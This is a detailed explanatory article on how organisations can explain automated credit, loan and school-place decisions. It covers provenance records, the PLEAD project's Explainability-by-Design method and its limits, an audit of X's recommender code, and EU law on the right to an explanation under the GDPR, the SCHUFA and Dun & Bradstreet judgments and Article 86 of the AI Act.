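| Autonomy | Sent automatically or on request | Sent automatically |
| Trigger | The event that prompts it | The refusal |
| Content | Minimum content, sensitivity and confidentiality | How the school's criteria applied to the child |
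| Scope | One case or many | This child only |
| Explainability goal | What the reader should understand or be able to do | Know the reasons, judge their fairness and contest them |
| Intended recipient | Who reads it | The parents |
| Criticality | Required or recommended | Required |

If two requirements have the same entries in every row, one explanation may satisfy both. The table also gives engineers something more precise to work from than the law does. The admissions code requires "the reason why admission was refused" but doesn't specify which facts count as the reason. Tsakalakis and colleagues leave that decision to a "legal engineer", a person with legal training who works with both the lawyers and the programmers. They acknowledge that this interpretation can't be fully automated and that it can oversimplify the law.

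Their sample letter is addressed to the parents of Chris, a child who did not get a place at Bassett Green Primary, which had 616 applications for 175 places. It tells them that Chris ranked 33rd in the last category, children living closest to the school, and that the school admitted only the first 18 from that category. It also lists how many children the school admitted in each category. Those numbers add up to 185, ten more than the places available. The example is invented, but parents who received such a letter could use the discrepancy in an appeal. They could not have found it in a letter that only called the school oversubscribed.

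The sample explanations for a refused loan differ much depending on who will read them. The applicant learns that the credit file contains three late payments, each with a record number, and that an officer can review the decision if some of the data are wrong. Staff get a longer version, which adds the 750-point threshold for approval and the fact that the bank used electoral register data to match the applicant's identity. The error in the loan example was in the identity matching. Only the staff version explains how the bank did the matching, though the applicant is better placed to notice a wrong match. The applicant does see the late payments, and in another sample the bank offers credit after the applicant presents new evidence about two of them.

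### From a legal requirement to a sentence

Huynh and colleagues turned these classifications into working software with a method they call Explainability-by-Design. An organisation using it plans its explanations while building the decision pipeline, rather than investigating each decision after someone complains.

The method starts with a written requirement. For example, an applicant who is refused a credit card must be told that the decision was automated and which main data the system used. A legal expert records who the explanation is for and the minimum it must contain, and writes an example sentence.

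Next, a data engineer builds provenance templates, which are small pieces of a PROV graph with blanks in them. One template links an electoral register entry to the organisation that provided it but leaves both names blank. When the bank processes an application, its system logs the values for the blanks. In PLEAD's credit card scenario, for example, one entry is record 1988 and one electoral authority is provider 2. The software stores these values and assembles the full graph only when someone requests an explanation.

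The engineer then writes a query that picks out the relevant part of the graph. The following is a simplified version of the query for credit records.

```
FIND     decision, link, record
WHERE    decision has the type "Decision"
AND      link leads from decision back to record,
         directly or through other items
AND      record has the type "CreditRecord"
RETURN   all matching records as one list
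```

Common graph query languages did not suit this job. SPARQL, for instance, can follow a path through a graph but returns only the two ends. The links in a PROV graph also contain useful information, such as when an activity used an item. Huynh and colleagues therefore extended an existing database engine and designed their own query language for it.

The last component is a sentence plan, a grammatical outline with places for the query's results. For this query, the plan specifies the verb "impact", the object "credit score", the past tense and a list of records. A language library called SimpleNLG converts the plan into grammatical English. If the query finds one late payment, number 956, the finished text is:

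> Your credit score was impacted by a late payment (records/956).

If the query finds more than one record, the software joins them with "and". The record number can link to the entry so that the reader can check it. A dictionary changes "your" to "their" when the reader is on the bank's staff.

The word "impacted" is too strong, because the query finds every credit record in the decision's history without testing whether any of them changed the score. If the software followed the same plan for a record that the scoring formula ignores, the applicant would still read that this record had affected their score. Huynh and colleagues suggest running a method such as SHAP or LIME and storing the results in the provenance record. A query could then select only the records that affected the score, though the usual problems with attributions would still apply.

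### Fixed sentences or generated ones

Huynh and colleagues used sentence plans instead of generative AI, although a language model could write smoother text. They did so because organisations have a legal duty to explain these decisions, so the text must be precise and not misleading, and generative models can produce false or biased statements. A lawyer can approve the wording of a fixed plan once, because only the data change from one applicant to the next.

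A fixed plan prevents the software from inventing a late payment, which is a good reason to use one, but the lawyer and the engineer can still approve a poor sentence that the software then sends to everybody. The two contradictory lists for application 301 came from fixed text, as did the phrase "based on it application" in the same set of answers, where "it" should have been "your". Staff can at least correct such an error once for all applicants.

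### Costs and reactions

Huynh and colleagues applied the method to two simulated pipelines, which they developed with a credit reference agency and a local education authority.

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Finished sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The credit card work took longer partly because the team was still building the software it needed. For school places, the software was ready and the team could reuse some of the earlier work, for instance by changing "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school". The team therefore considers two hours per sentence the more typical figure. It even considers this an upper limit, because it had no graphical tools.

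That isn't a reliable basis for other organisations' budgets. The engineers were three of the researchers, who knew the method better than anyone. They also estimated their work rather than timing it, using the dates of the first and last changes to the files and the share of their time that each engineer spent on the project (50%, 25% and 5%). If those shares held throughout, the school figure represents about four working days on the calendar. It leaves out the legal analysis, building the reusable software, connecting to a real decision pipeline and checking the explanations with the people who would use them. For a lender whose data pass through several suppliers' systems, the connection alone could easily take more work than writing the sentences.

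The team's file history also shows that the steps do not always run in order. The engineers had to revise earlier work on 13 occasions, sometimes because a sentence needed data that the templates had not captured. In a simulation, an engineer can add the missing data and run the decision again, but a lender that discovers such a gap after refusing someone would have to explain the refusal without the missing data.

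Eight people from the credit reference agency and four from a school admissions team gave feedback on the explanations. Huynh and colleagues report that the participants were "overwhelmingly positive" about the explanations' usefulness. According to Tsakalakis and colleagues, the focus groups took place at Experian UK and Southampton City Council, and every participant thought the explanations went further than their organisation's existing ones. The participants were staff who produce explanations or answer questions from the public, and their organisations had helped to design the samples. Their feedback is useful evidence that the explanations would fit into their work, but it doesn't show whether a refused applicant or a disappointed parent would understand them.

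### What has followed since 2023

PLEAD aimed to produce a tool that organisations could adopt. Krause (2022), in *Cracking the black box*, reports that the project had a £600,000 grant and that its partners included Experian, Southampton City Council and the technology company Roke. The ICO's guidance also cites the loan demonstrator as an example of how to explain what happens to data before they reach a model. But there is no public sign that any lender, credit agency or council uses the software for real decisions. In August 2026, PLEAD's website, *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, still offered the same loan, credit card and school place scenarios.

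Experian, one of the partners, has since released an assistant that helps financial institutions document and validate their models (Experian, 2025). This could improve the records that banks keep about models, but its stated purpose is governance rather than explaining a refusal to a particular applicant.

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, use PROV-compliant software to save the data, the preparation steps and the finished formula while a model is being built. They tested one record by following its steps in a spreadsheet and got the same formula, though this was an easy case because the model was a straight line through a set of points. For a more complex model, they stored counterfactual explanations in the record, along with the data and inputs behind the model. A lender that did this could look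 up what it had told an applicant even after replacing the model.

PROV has also spread to newer kinds of AI system. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes PROV records that let an auditor see which model version drafted an argument and which person approved it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) discusses an extension of PROV that covers the prompts and responses of AI agents.

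*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that gives a provenance record to a language model, which then answers the user's questions in conversation. Huynh and colleagues rejected this approach. The prototype explains a system that learns to describe categories, such as Oscar-winning actors, from examples. A user can ask where the examples came from, then ask for more or less detail, which no fixed sentence plan allows. In one exchange, the user asked about actors who had won an Oscar for something other than acting, and the chatbot replied that its information did not cover this.

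In the evaluation, language models instead of real people played six kinds of user, such as a curious citizen and a data sceptic, and another language model graded the conversations. Average scores for correctness ranged from 4.2 to 5 out of 5, depending on the type of user, and those for engagement from 3.2 to 4. The framework supports models such as GPT-4, which are far behind the current ones, so a newer model might well do better. But these averages don't measure how often the chatbot gives an applicant a false reason, which a lender would need to know.

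## What does a record of the process leave out?

A provenance record can show which data entered a model and what score came out, but not how the model produced that score. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their loan demonstrator. Its graph represents training the model as one activity and scoring an application as another, so the model stays a black box.

The graph also doesn't show whether the data influenced the result. Its link "used" means only that software passed the data to a step, which Huynh and colleagues call "syntactic usage". If the lender in the loan example passed the applicant's whole file to the scoring program, the recent house move that the formula ignores would get the same kind of link as the late payment. To find out which of them affected the score, the lender has to run the model.

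A missing link in the record is better evidence than a recorded one. If the applicant's sex never reached the scoring program, the model can't have read it, although it could have relied on other inputs correlated with sex. This holds only if the record covers everything the program received.

### A refusal without a reason

A record can also leave a person's decision unexplained. The record of application 48 lists the officer, the inputs and the review policy, but not why the officer overruled the recommendation to approve the loan. The officer might have doubted the stated income or clicked the wrong button, and the graph would look the same.

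PROV has no specific class for the motives behind an action, as Solozobov (2026) notes in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. Solozobov's proposed template for logging a single decision, the Decision Event Schema, would fill this gap. When a person overrides a model, the schema requires the person's identity (normally a pseudonym), the time, the original and new results, and a rationale. An optional field records how long after the system's output the person acted.

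An officer could still satisfy the schema by typing "in line with policy". A follow-up paper, Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), concedes that the logged data cannot show whether an override was substantive or ceremonial. An override after two seconds would look suspicious, but an officer who took ten minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

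### Events that nobody logged

Programmers usually decide in advance what an application will record and when. Singh and colleagues call this disclosed provenance and note that it captures only what somebody programmed it to. If nobody at the lender thought to log the step that matched the late payment to the applicant, no later query can recover it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes a similar problem, "unwitting opacity", in which the people responsible for a system don't think to record something, perhaps because they don't know that it matters. An explanation can also omit an event that was logged. The demonstrator's queries look for particular labels, so they skip any item that lacks the right one.

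The alternative is observed provenance, in which the operating system or another platform records the data passing between programs. It needs no help from the programs' developers. In the loan example, it could show that the matching software read the agency's file and then changed the applicant's. It probably wouldn't show why the software treated two similar names as one person, and it can't capture what an employee was thinking. Its records are also very large and complicated. Singh and colleagues expect that most organisations will need both kinds.

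Cobbe and colleagues say that recording everything isn't a good solution either, because investigators may have too much material to sift through. They also warn that an incomplete record can mislead investigators about where a fault lies. If a lender logged every detail of the scoring but nothing about the matching, the record would encourage investigators to look for the fault in the scoring formula, even if it was in the matching.

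Missing entries are hard to detect from the log alone. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguish a log's integrity from its completeness, because a log can contain only genuine entries and still omit others. They propose comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps and in which every relevant action must appear.

Suppose the lender claims that an officer reviews every application with a risk between 20 and 50. Its own log can't prove this, because a case that skipped the review might never have entered the log. But if an outside contractor sends all the decision letters, an auditor can compare the contractor's list with the logged reviews. If the log of reviews is complete, one letter for an application in this range without a matching review would disprove the claim. To confirm it, the auditor would have to find a review for every such letter.

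Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that nobody can confirm such a claim without an independent record. Their example, in which an AI agent sends emails, uses invented records, and they have not tried the method on a real organisation.

### Data from other companies

The lender's record may begin when the credit agency's report arrives. If the agency made the mistaken match, the lender's record could be complete and unaltered and still show only that the agency reported a late payment. Solozobov describes such a record as faithful to what the system received, even if the system should have received something else.

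The decision provenance that Singh and colleagues propose would follow the data through the whole decision pipeline, including the parts that belong to other companies. This requires a common format and a way to reconcile different companies' records. The Decision Event Schema could help, because it has a field for earlier decisions that fed into the current one. The lender's record could then link to the agency's record of the match.

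The pointer is useless if the agency kept no record or refuses to share it. Companies have competing interests in the record because it may show who has to pay for a mistake. It may also clear them, which gives a careful agency a reason to keep one. Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations could use contracts to require access to information about how others handle their data. A lender could ask for this access before signing with an agency, and it would probably be much harder to get after a dispute had started. Their paper makes a proposal and lists research problems, but they did not build or test a system that works across companies.

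### Decisions made outside the software

The scoring program contains no record of the meeting at which the lender chose its limit of 50. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to document such steps as well, so that an outsider can review the whole process, an approach they call reviewability.

The idea comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly ask whether a public body followed a proper process, and seldom whether it reached the right result. For example, a public body must not rely on relevant information that is factually wrong. A judge could apply that rule to a credit decision based on somebody else's late payment without understanding the scoring model. Cobbe and colleagues suggest examining private lenders' decisions in a similarly broad way, but they do not suggest holding lenders to the same legal standards.

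They divide the process into four stages. The last column of the table gives records that would help in the loan example.

| Stage | Steps | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Minutes of the meeting that set the limits, the contract with the credit agency |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Tests of how often the matching software confuses people with similar names |
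| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The match for this applicant, the refusal letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints about mistaken matches and the lender's response |

The records have to cover what staff did, because daily practice often differs from the manual. For example, a rule that staff must check doubtful matches doesn't show that anyone checked a particular match.

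Reviewability is a framework for deciding what to record. Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to future work and do not test the framework on an organisation. They also accept that even a reviewable system may reveal little about the business around it, including why the company automated the decision.

### Altered records

A lender facing a complaint might be tempted to alter its records to look better. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different string. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone changed an old entry from "matched by name" to "matched by name and date of birth", its hash would differ from the copy in the next entry.

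But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes after changing an entry, and the chain will look intact. Digital signatures make this harder because they require a secret key, though the lender may well hold that key. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend giving another party a checkpoint, such as the latest hash sent out every night. A rewritten chain would no longer produce the same hash, so the other party could prove that someone had changed the log. The checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the lender sent it.

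None of this proves that an entry was true when it was recorded. In the loan example, the chain would preserve the false late payment as securely as any other entry.

People may also falsify an entry before they save it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) presents a survey on record-keeping, answered by 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A chain with an outside checkpoint would expose the bulk changes, but not an entry that someone had embellished before saving it.

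### Personal data in the log

A record detailed enough to trace the late payment also describes the applicant's finances and the work of the lender's staff. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could reveal a lot if they leaked, and that police or surveillance programmes might want them. They recommend access controls, encryption and a log of who has opened the records.

Solozobov goes further and would store hashes of personal inputs instead of the inputs themselves. An investigator could then check whether a credit report was the one the lender had used by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. However, the applicant would see only a meaningless string and couldn't spot the late payment, so the lender would still need readable data somewhere to explain the refusal. Unless the lender mixes in a secret value, hashing also gives little privacy for a yes-or-no input like L, because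 anyone can hash 0 and 1 and see which result matches.

A record of the process can't keep personal data forever, because data protection law limits how long organisations may store them and sometimes requires their erasure. Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, so Solozobov proposes storing the personal data outside the chain, or encrypting them and later destroying the key. The chain then stays intact, but the explanation is lost. An applicant who learned about the late payment after the erasure could prove little more than that a decision had been made. The schema includes a field for the minimum storage period, but somebody still has to decide how long people need to discover a mistake and complain.

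### What a record must contain

The Decision Event Schema has six groups of fields, covering the inputs, the logic, other systems involved, the quality of the decision, human overrides and timing. Only ten fields are compulsory in every record. If the lender used the schema's "lightweight" level, a valid record of the loan example could show that a model refused the application at a certain time and nobody overrode it, without including the late payment or the version of the model. Solozobov intends the full level for high-stakes decisions, which should include loans, but the organisation chooses the level.

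Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and used published speed tests to estimate whether secure logging systems could handle the schema. The follow-up paper rates how many of the six groups a system would fill without extra logging. A system of fixed rules fills five, one that combines a model with rules (as in the loan example) fills three, and a model with human review fills one. These are the author's own ratings, and neither paper tests the schema on live decisions.

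Brandes instead starts from what a reader should be able to do with a record. The record is sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it (or learn why that is impossible) and challenge it. This standard leads to ten questions, which the table applies to the published record of application 48. Huynh and colleagues created that record years earlier for a different purpose.

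| Question | Application 48 |
|---|---|
| What was the request or claim, and who made it? | An applicant asked for $35,000 |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | Partly clear from the predicted risk of 0.354 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The form, credit history, FICO score and recommendation |
| Who decided? | Officer staff/112 |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The 2019 review policy, but not how it applied |
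| What was the outcome, and how long does it hold? | Refusal, with no period |
| What does the decision not establish? | No answer |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No answer |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | No answer |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No answer |

Software can check that a record has an answer in every field and that the answers agree with each other. Brandes tested such checks on three invented records, from which he made 164 versions with one defect each. Ordinary schema validation rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section, and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Additional checks caught the other defects, which was almost certain because Brandes had designed both the defects and the checks.

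Two further invented records passed every check. In one, Brandes rewrote a disagreement among the people labelling an item as a unanimous vote. Only a comparison with somebody else's record would have exposed the falsehood. The other record was accurate but described a rule applied against the recorded evidence. A careful reader could find that error by applying the rule again. A sufficient record can therefore describe a wrong decision, and it helps people discover the error.

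Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different online platform, giving reasons for restricting content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit these statements to a public database. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. None explained how to challenge the decision, although the law requires platforms to include this in the version they send to the user. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so the counts are approximate. Nobody has tested whether people understand or challenge decisions better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one.

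### Where the trail ends at X

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tried to trace decisions back through the code of the recommender that chooses posts for users of the social network X. X had published about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each component back to its sources, ignoring code that the current system no longer calls. Leftover code from 2023 contained 36 references to missing settings, which they could otherwise have mistaken for gaps in the live system.

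They found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something X did not publish. At three of these, the logic is public but the settings or data are missing. At six, the code calls a model, service or data source that outsiders can't inspect, and at four, the public code gives little more than a name. The 30 weights that determine how much likes, replies and other reactions count are all 0 in the public code, because X sets the real values elsewhere.

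X's ranking system also shows the difference between using an input and being influenced by it. In 2023, if a post's author had a paid verification badge, X's code multiplied the post's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. X no longer uses those multipliers, but the badge is still an input to the ranking model. Because the model isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether the badge still helps a post, or by how much.

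Grok, X's language model, also gives some posts labels such as "spam" when that part of the system is switched on. X stores and reuses each label. An auditor would need the stored label, because running Grok again on the same post might produce a different one, even with the same model and instructions.

Bekavac and Mayer audited only the published code and did not observe the system running, so they can't tell which optional parts X has switched on or how often a filter removes a post. They also did not examine the rewritten version of the recommender that X published in January 2026.

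## What does EU law require an explanation to contain?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Several of its provisions cover automated decisions, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether they together create a right to an explanation. If the lender in the loan example operated in the EU, the applicant could rely on the following provisions.

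| Provision | What it gives the applicant |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice that the lender makes automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Article 15 | On request, the same information, a copy of the applicant's data and whatever the lender knows about where the data came from |
| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects |
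| Recital 71 | A statement that people should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 13 covers data the lender collects from the applicant, and Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a credit agency. Article 22 has three exceptions, which let a lender automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must at least let the applicant express a point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

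An explanation is not on that list and appears only in Recital 71. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They pointed out that legislators had considered including this right in the binding text but left it out. On their reading, Articles 13 to 15 require only a general description of how a system works, which a lender could write before anybody applied. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. An applicant who knows only that the lender uses a statistical model has no basis for contesting its decision.

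### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions, and a company that sells credit scores can argue that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this to a woman the court papers call OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret.

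If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as having made a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, prevented this by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract (CJEU, 2023).

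The ruling does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. In SCHUFA's case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. The judges took this from the German court's description of the facts, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. An agency whose customers weigh its score against much other information could still argue that it makes no decisions.

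The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The German court seriously doubted that the national law on scoring qualified as one, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide.

The automatic refusal in the loan example is plainly a decision, and the lender made it. The credit agency supplied a record of one late payment, not a score, so the SCHUFA ruling probably wouldn't require the agency to explain the refusal. The applicant could still ask the agency for the data it holds about them and have the mistake corrected.

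### The procedure and principles actually applied

In the next important case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, the agency disclosed a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good creditworthiness, so it did little to explain the refusal.

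A court in Vienna had to decide what further information the agency must give CK, and appointed an expert. The expert said that the agency had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

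The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the academic dispute. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. It compared translations of "meaningful information", some of which suggest usefulness and others importance, and decided that the meanings complement each other. Its main argument was that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and it bases the right on a binding article, with Recital 71 as support.

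The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so a clear account of a different calculation is not enough. If the refusal was based on a different profile from the one disclosed to CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had produced that profile and why the results differed.

Under this requirement, a lender that has replaced its model since refusing someone would have to explain the old one. It would need to know which version ran, which a provenance record could show. The requirement may also be hard to meet with methods like LIME, which only approximate the model. The judgment doesn't discuss such methods, so a court might accept one that was accurate enough.

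The CJEU also ruled out "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would therefore have been too technical on its own, even though it might have helped someone check the result. The court also said that complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining. The loan example is borderline because its formula fits on one line. The formula would probably pass with the applicant's values filled in and a sentence or two of explanation.

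The judges then suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, describes this kind of counterfactual explanation as a good method and cites the 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that proposed it.

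However, the suggestion leaves the assessment to the national court and doesn't specify which change the controller should describe. A lender with many true counterfactuals could pick one that draws attention away from an awkward input. The ruling limits this a little by requiring the explanation to show which of the person's data the system used. In the loan example, a letter like the following would probably satisfy the judgment.

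> Our software estimated a 57% risk that you would not repay. It automatically refuses applications when the risk is above 50%. It based the estimate on your high debts relative to your income, a late payment on your credit file and your short credit history. Without the late payment, or with a normal level of debt for your income, a loan officer would have reviewed your application.

A list of the three inputs, without the last sentence, might not be enough. The provisional English text of the judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the phrase "procedure and principles" also suggests that a list of inputs is not enough, because it describes neither.

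### The data behind the explanation

The sample letter mentions a late payment, so the applicant would have reason to suspect a mistake. It doesn't give the date, the amount or the creditor, or show how the entry got into the file. The Vienna court had asked whether the "logic involved" includes information about where the inputs came from. The CJEU did not answer that part of the question directly, but it said that checking the accuracy of one's data falls under a different part of Article 15, the general right to see the data.

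So the loan applicant should ask under Article 15 for an explanation of the decision, a copy of the data and the source of the data. But the GDPR requires the lender to give only the "available" information about the source. If the lender recorded that the entry came from the agency but never logged how its software matched the names, it could answer truthfully and the applicant would still not know who had made the mistake.

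The GDPR gives lenders some reason to keep better records. As the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the basic principles of data protection, including accuracy. A lender with no trace of the matching step would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care to match the right person. But this general duty of accountability doesn't require a log for each decision.

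### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian data protection law supported this argument because it generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because the interests must be weighed in each case.

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure could have worked for the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted, because a judge could use such a list to check CK's score without showing CK those people's finances.

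This arrangement is sensible, but it helps only people who complain, and a complaint can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The Court of Justice ruled on what the company had to do about it in February 2025, but that court only interprets the law, so the case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case that long over a contract worth €10 a month. The ruling probably benefits later applicants most, because its interpretation binds courts in every member state.

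### Two fines in Germany

Data protection authorities can act faster. In May 2023, Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to the entry *Deutsche Kreditbank* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. The bank's software had rejected a customer's credit card application despite a good credit history and a high income. When the customer asked for the reasons and the basis of the decision, the bank refused to provide them. The authority found that the refusal had also made the rejection harder to challenge.

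Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine, €492,000, on an unnamed financial company in a similar case. According to the authority's notice, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company had automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit and did not give them sufficient information when they asked why. The authority set a lower fine than it otherwise would have because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty.

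In both cases, the customers had good credit and couldn't understand the result. An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake in such cases, and people are most likely to complain. The fines show that a bank can't refuse to explain a decision. They are much weaker evidence of how good an explanation has to be, because the Berlin bank gave no reasons and the Hamburg notice doesn't include what the company told its customers. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way. A lender that sent the sample letter above would be in a much better position than either company.

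### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws that would have rewritten Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that opposes much of the package, warns in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the new wording could have made it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. For example, it would have been harder to argue that a lender's automated decision was unnecessary because a loan officer could have made it.

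In the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, a draft compromise of March 2026 dropped the rewrite of Article 22. But it kept another change, which would let controllers refuse a request for access if they could demonstrate an abusive intention. Since the right to an explanation now rests on Article 15, a lender might try to use this change against applicants who keep asking questions.

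EU lawmakers had not reached an agreement by the summer. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that a group of countries led by Germany and Poland blocked the Council's text at the end of June, and that the European Parliament was still preparing its position in July. Parliament could still bring the rewrite back. The consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 and the two judgments on it continue to apply.

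### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to an explanation. Most of the Act regulates the organisations that supply AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers), but Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. The European Parliament added it late in the legislative process, and the Commission's draft had no equivalent.

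The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, chooses job applicants or decides who gets a place at a school. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the "decision-making procedure" and the "main elements of the decision taken" (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

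Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Suppose an applicant in the loan example scores 35, and the application goes to a loan officer, who refuses it. If the officer genuinely reviewed the case and had the authority to approve the loan, the decision was not solely automated. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) point out that on a common reading Article 22 then doesn't apply, even if the officer trusted the score too much. Article 86 could still apply, because the officer used the score.

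It is debatable how much the score must have mattered for Article 86 to apply. A recital to the AI Act refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader test covering any use that could substantially influence the result. They argue that a narrow Article 86 would add almost nothing because the SCHUFA judgment had already extended Article 22. Wendehorst isn't neutral, having proposed individual rights of this kind before the Act was passed, but the argument is reasonable.

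The explanation must also cover more than the model. For the applicant who scored 35, the system's role was to send the case to an officer and show them the score. The main elements of the decision would include the officer's reasons, perhaps a doubt about the stated income. A list of Shapley values includes neither the system's role nor the officer's reasons. The provenance record of application 48, the fictitious loan that an officer refused without recording a reason, would not be enough either. CDBF's commentary suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could help courts interpret Article 86. If it does, the explanation would also have to be concise and intelligible.

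An EU school authority that allocates places with fixed rules may not be using an AI system, since the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to generate its outputs. Providers can also take some listed systems out of the high-risk category by showing that the systems do not substantially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that this exempts the deployer as well, but that a deployer can't become exempt by claiming to have used a high-risk system in a harmless way.

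Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR probably provides it for the fully automated refusal in the loan example. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and to a review by a human. It covers assessments even if they are only partly automated, so Article 86 may add little in lending. It could matter more for job applications.

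### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, the dates are now as follows.

| Provision | Subject | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Which systems are high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12 | Systems must be able to keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
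| Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs | 2 December 2027 |
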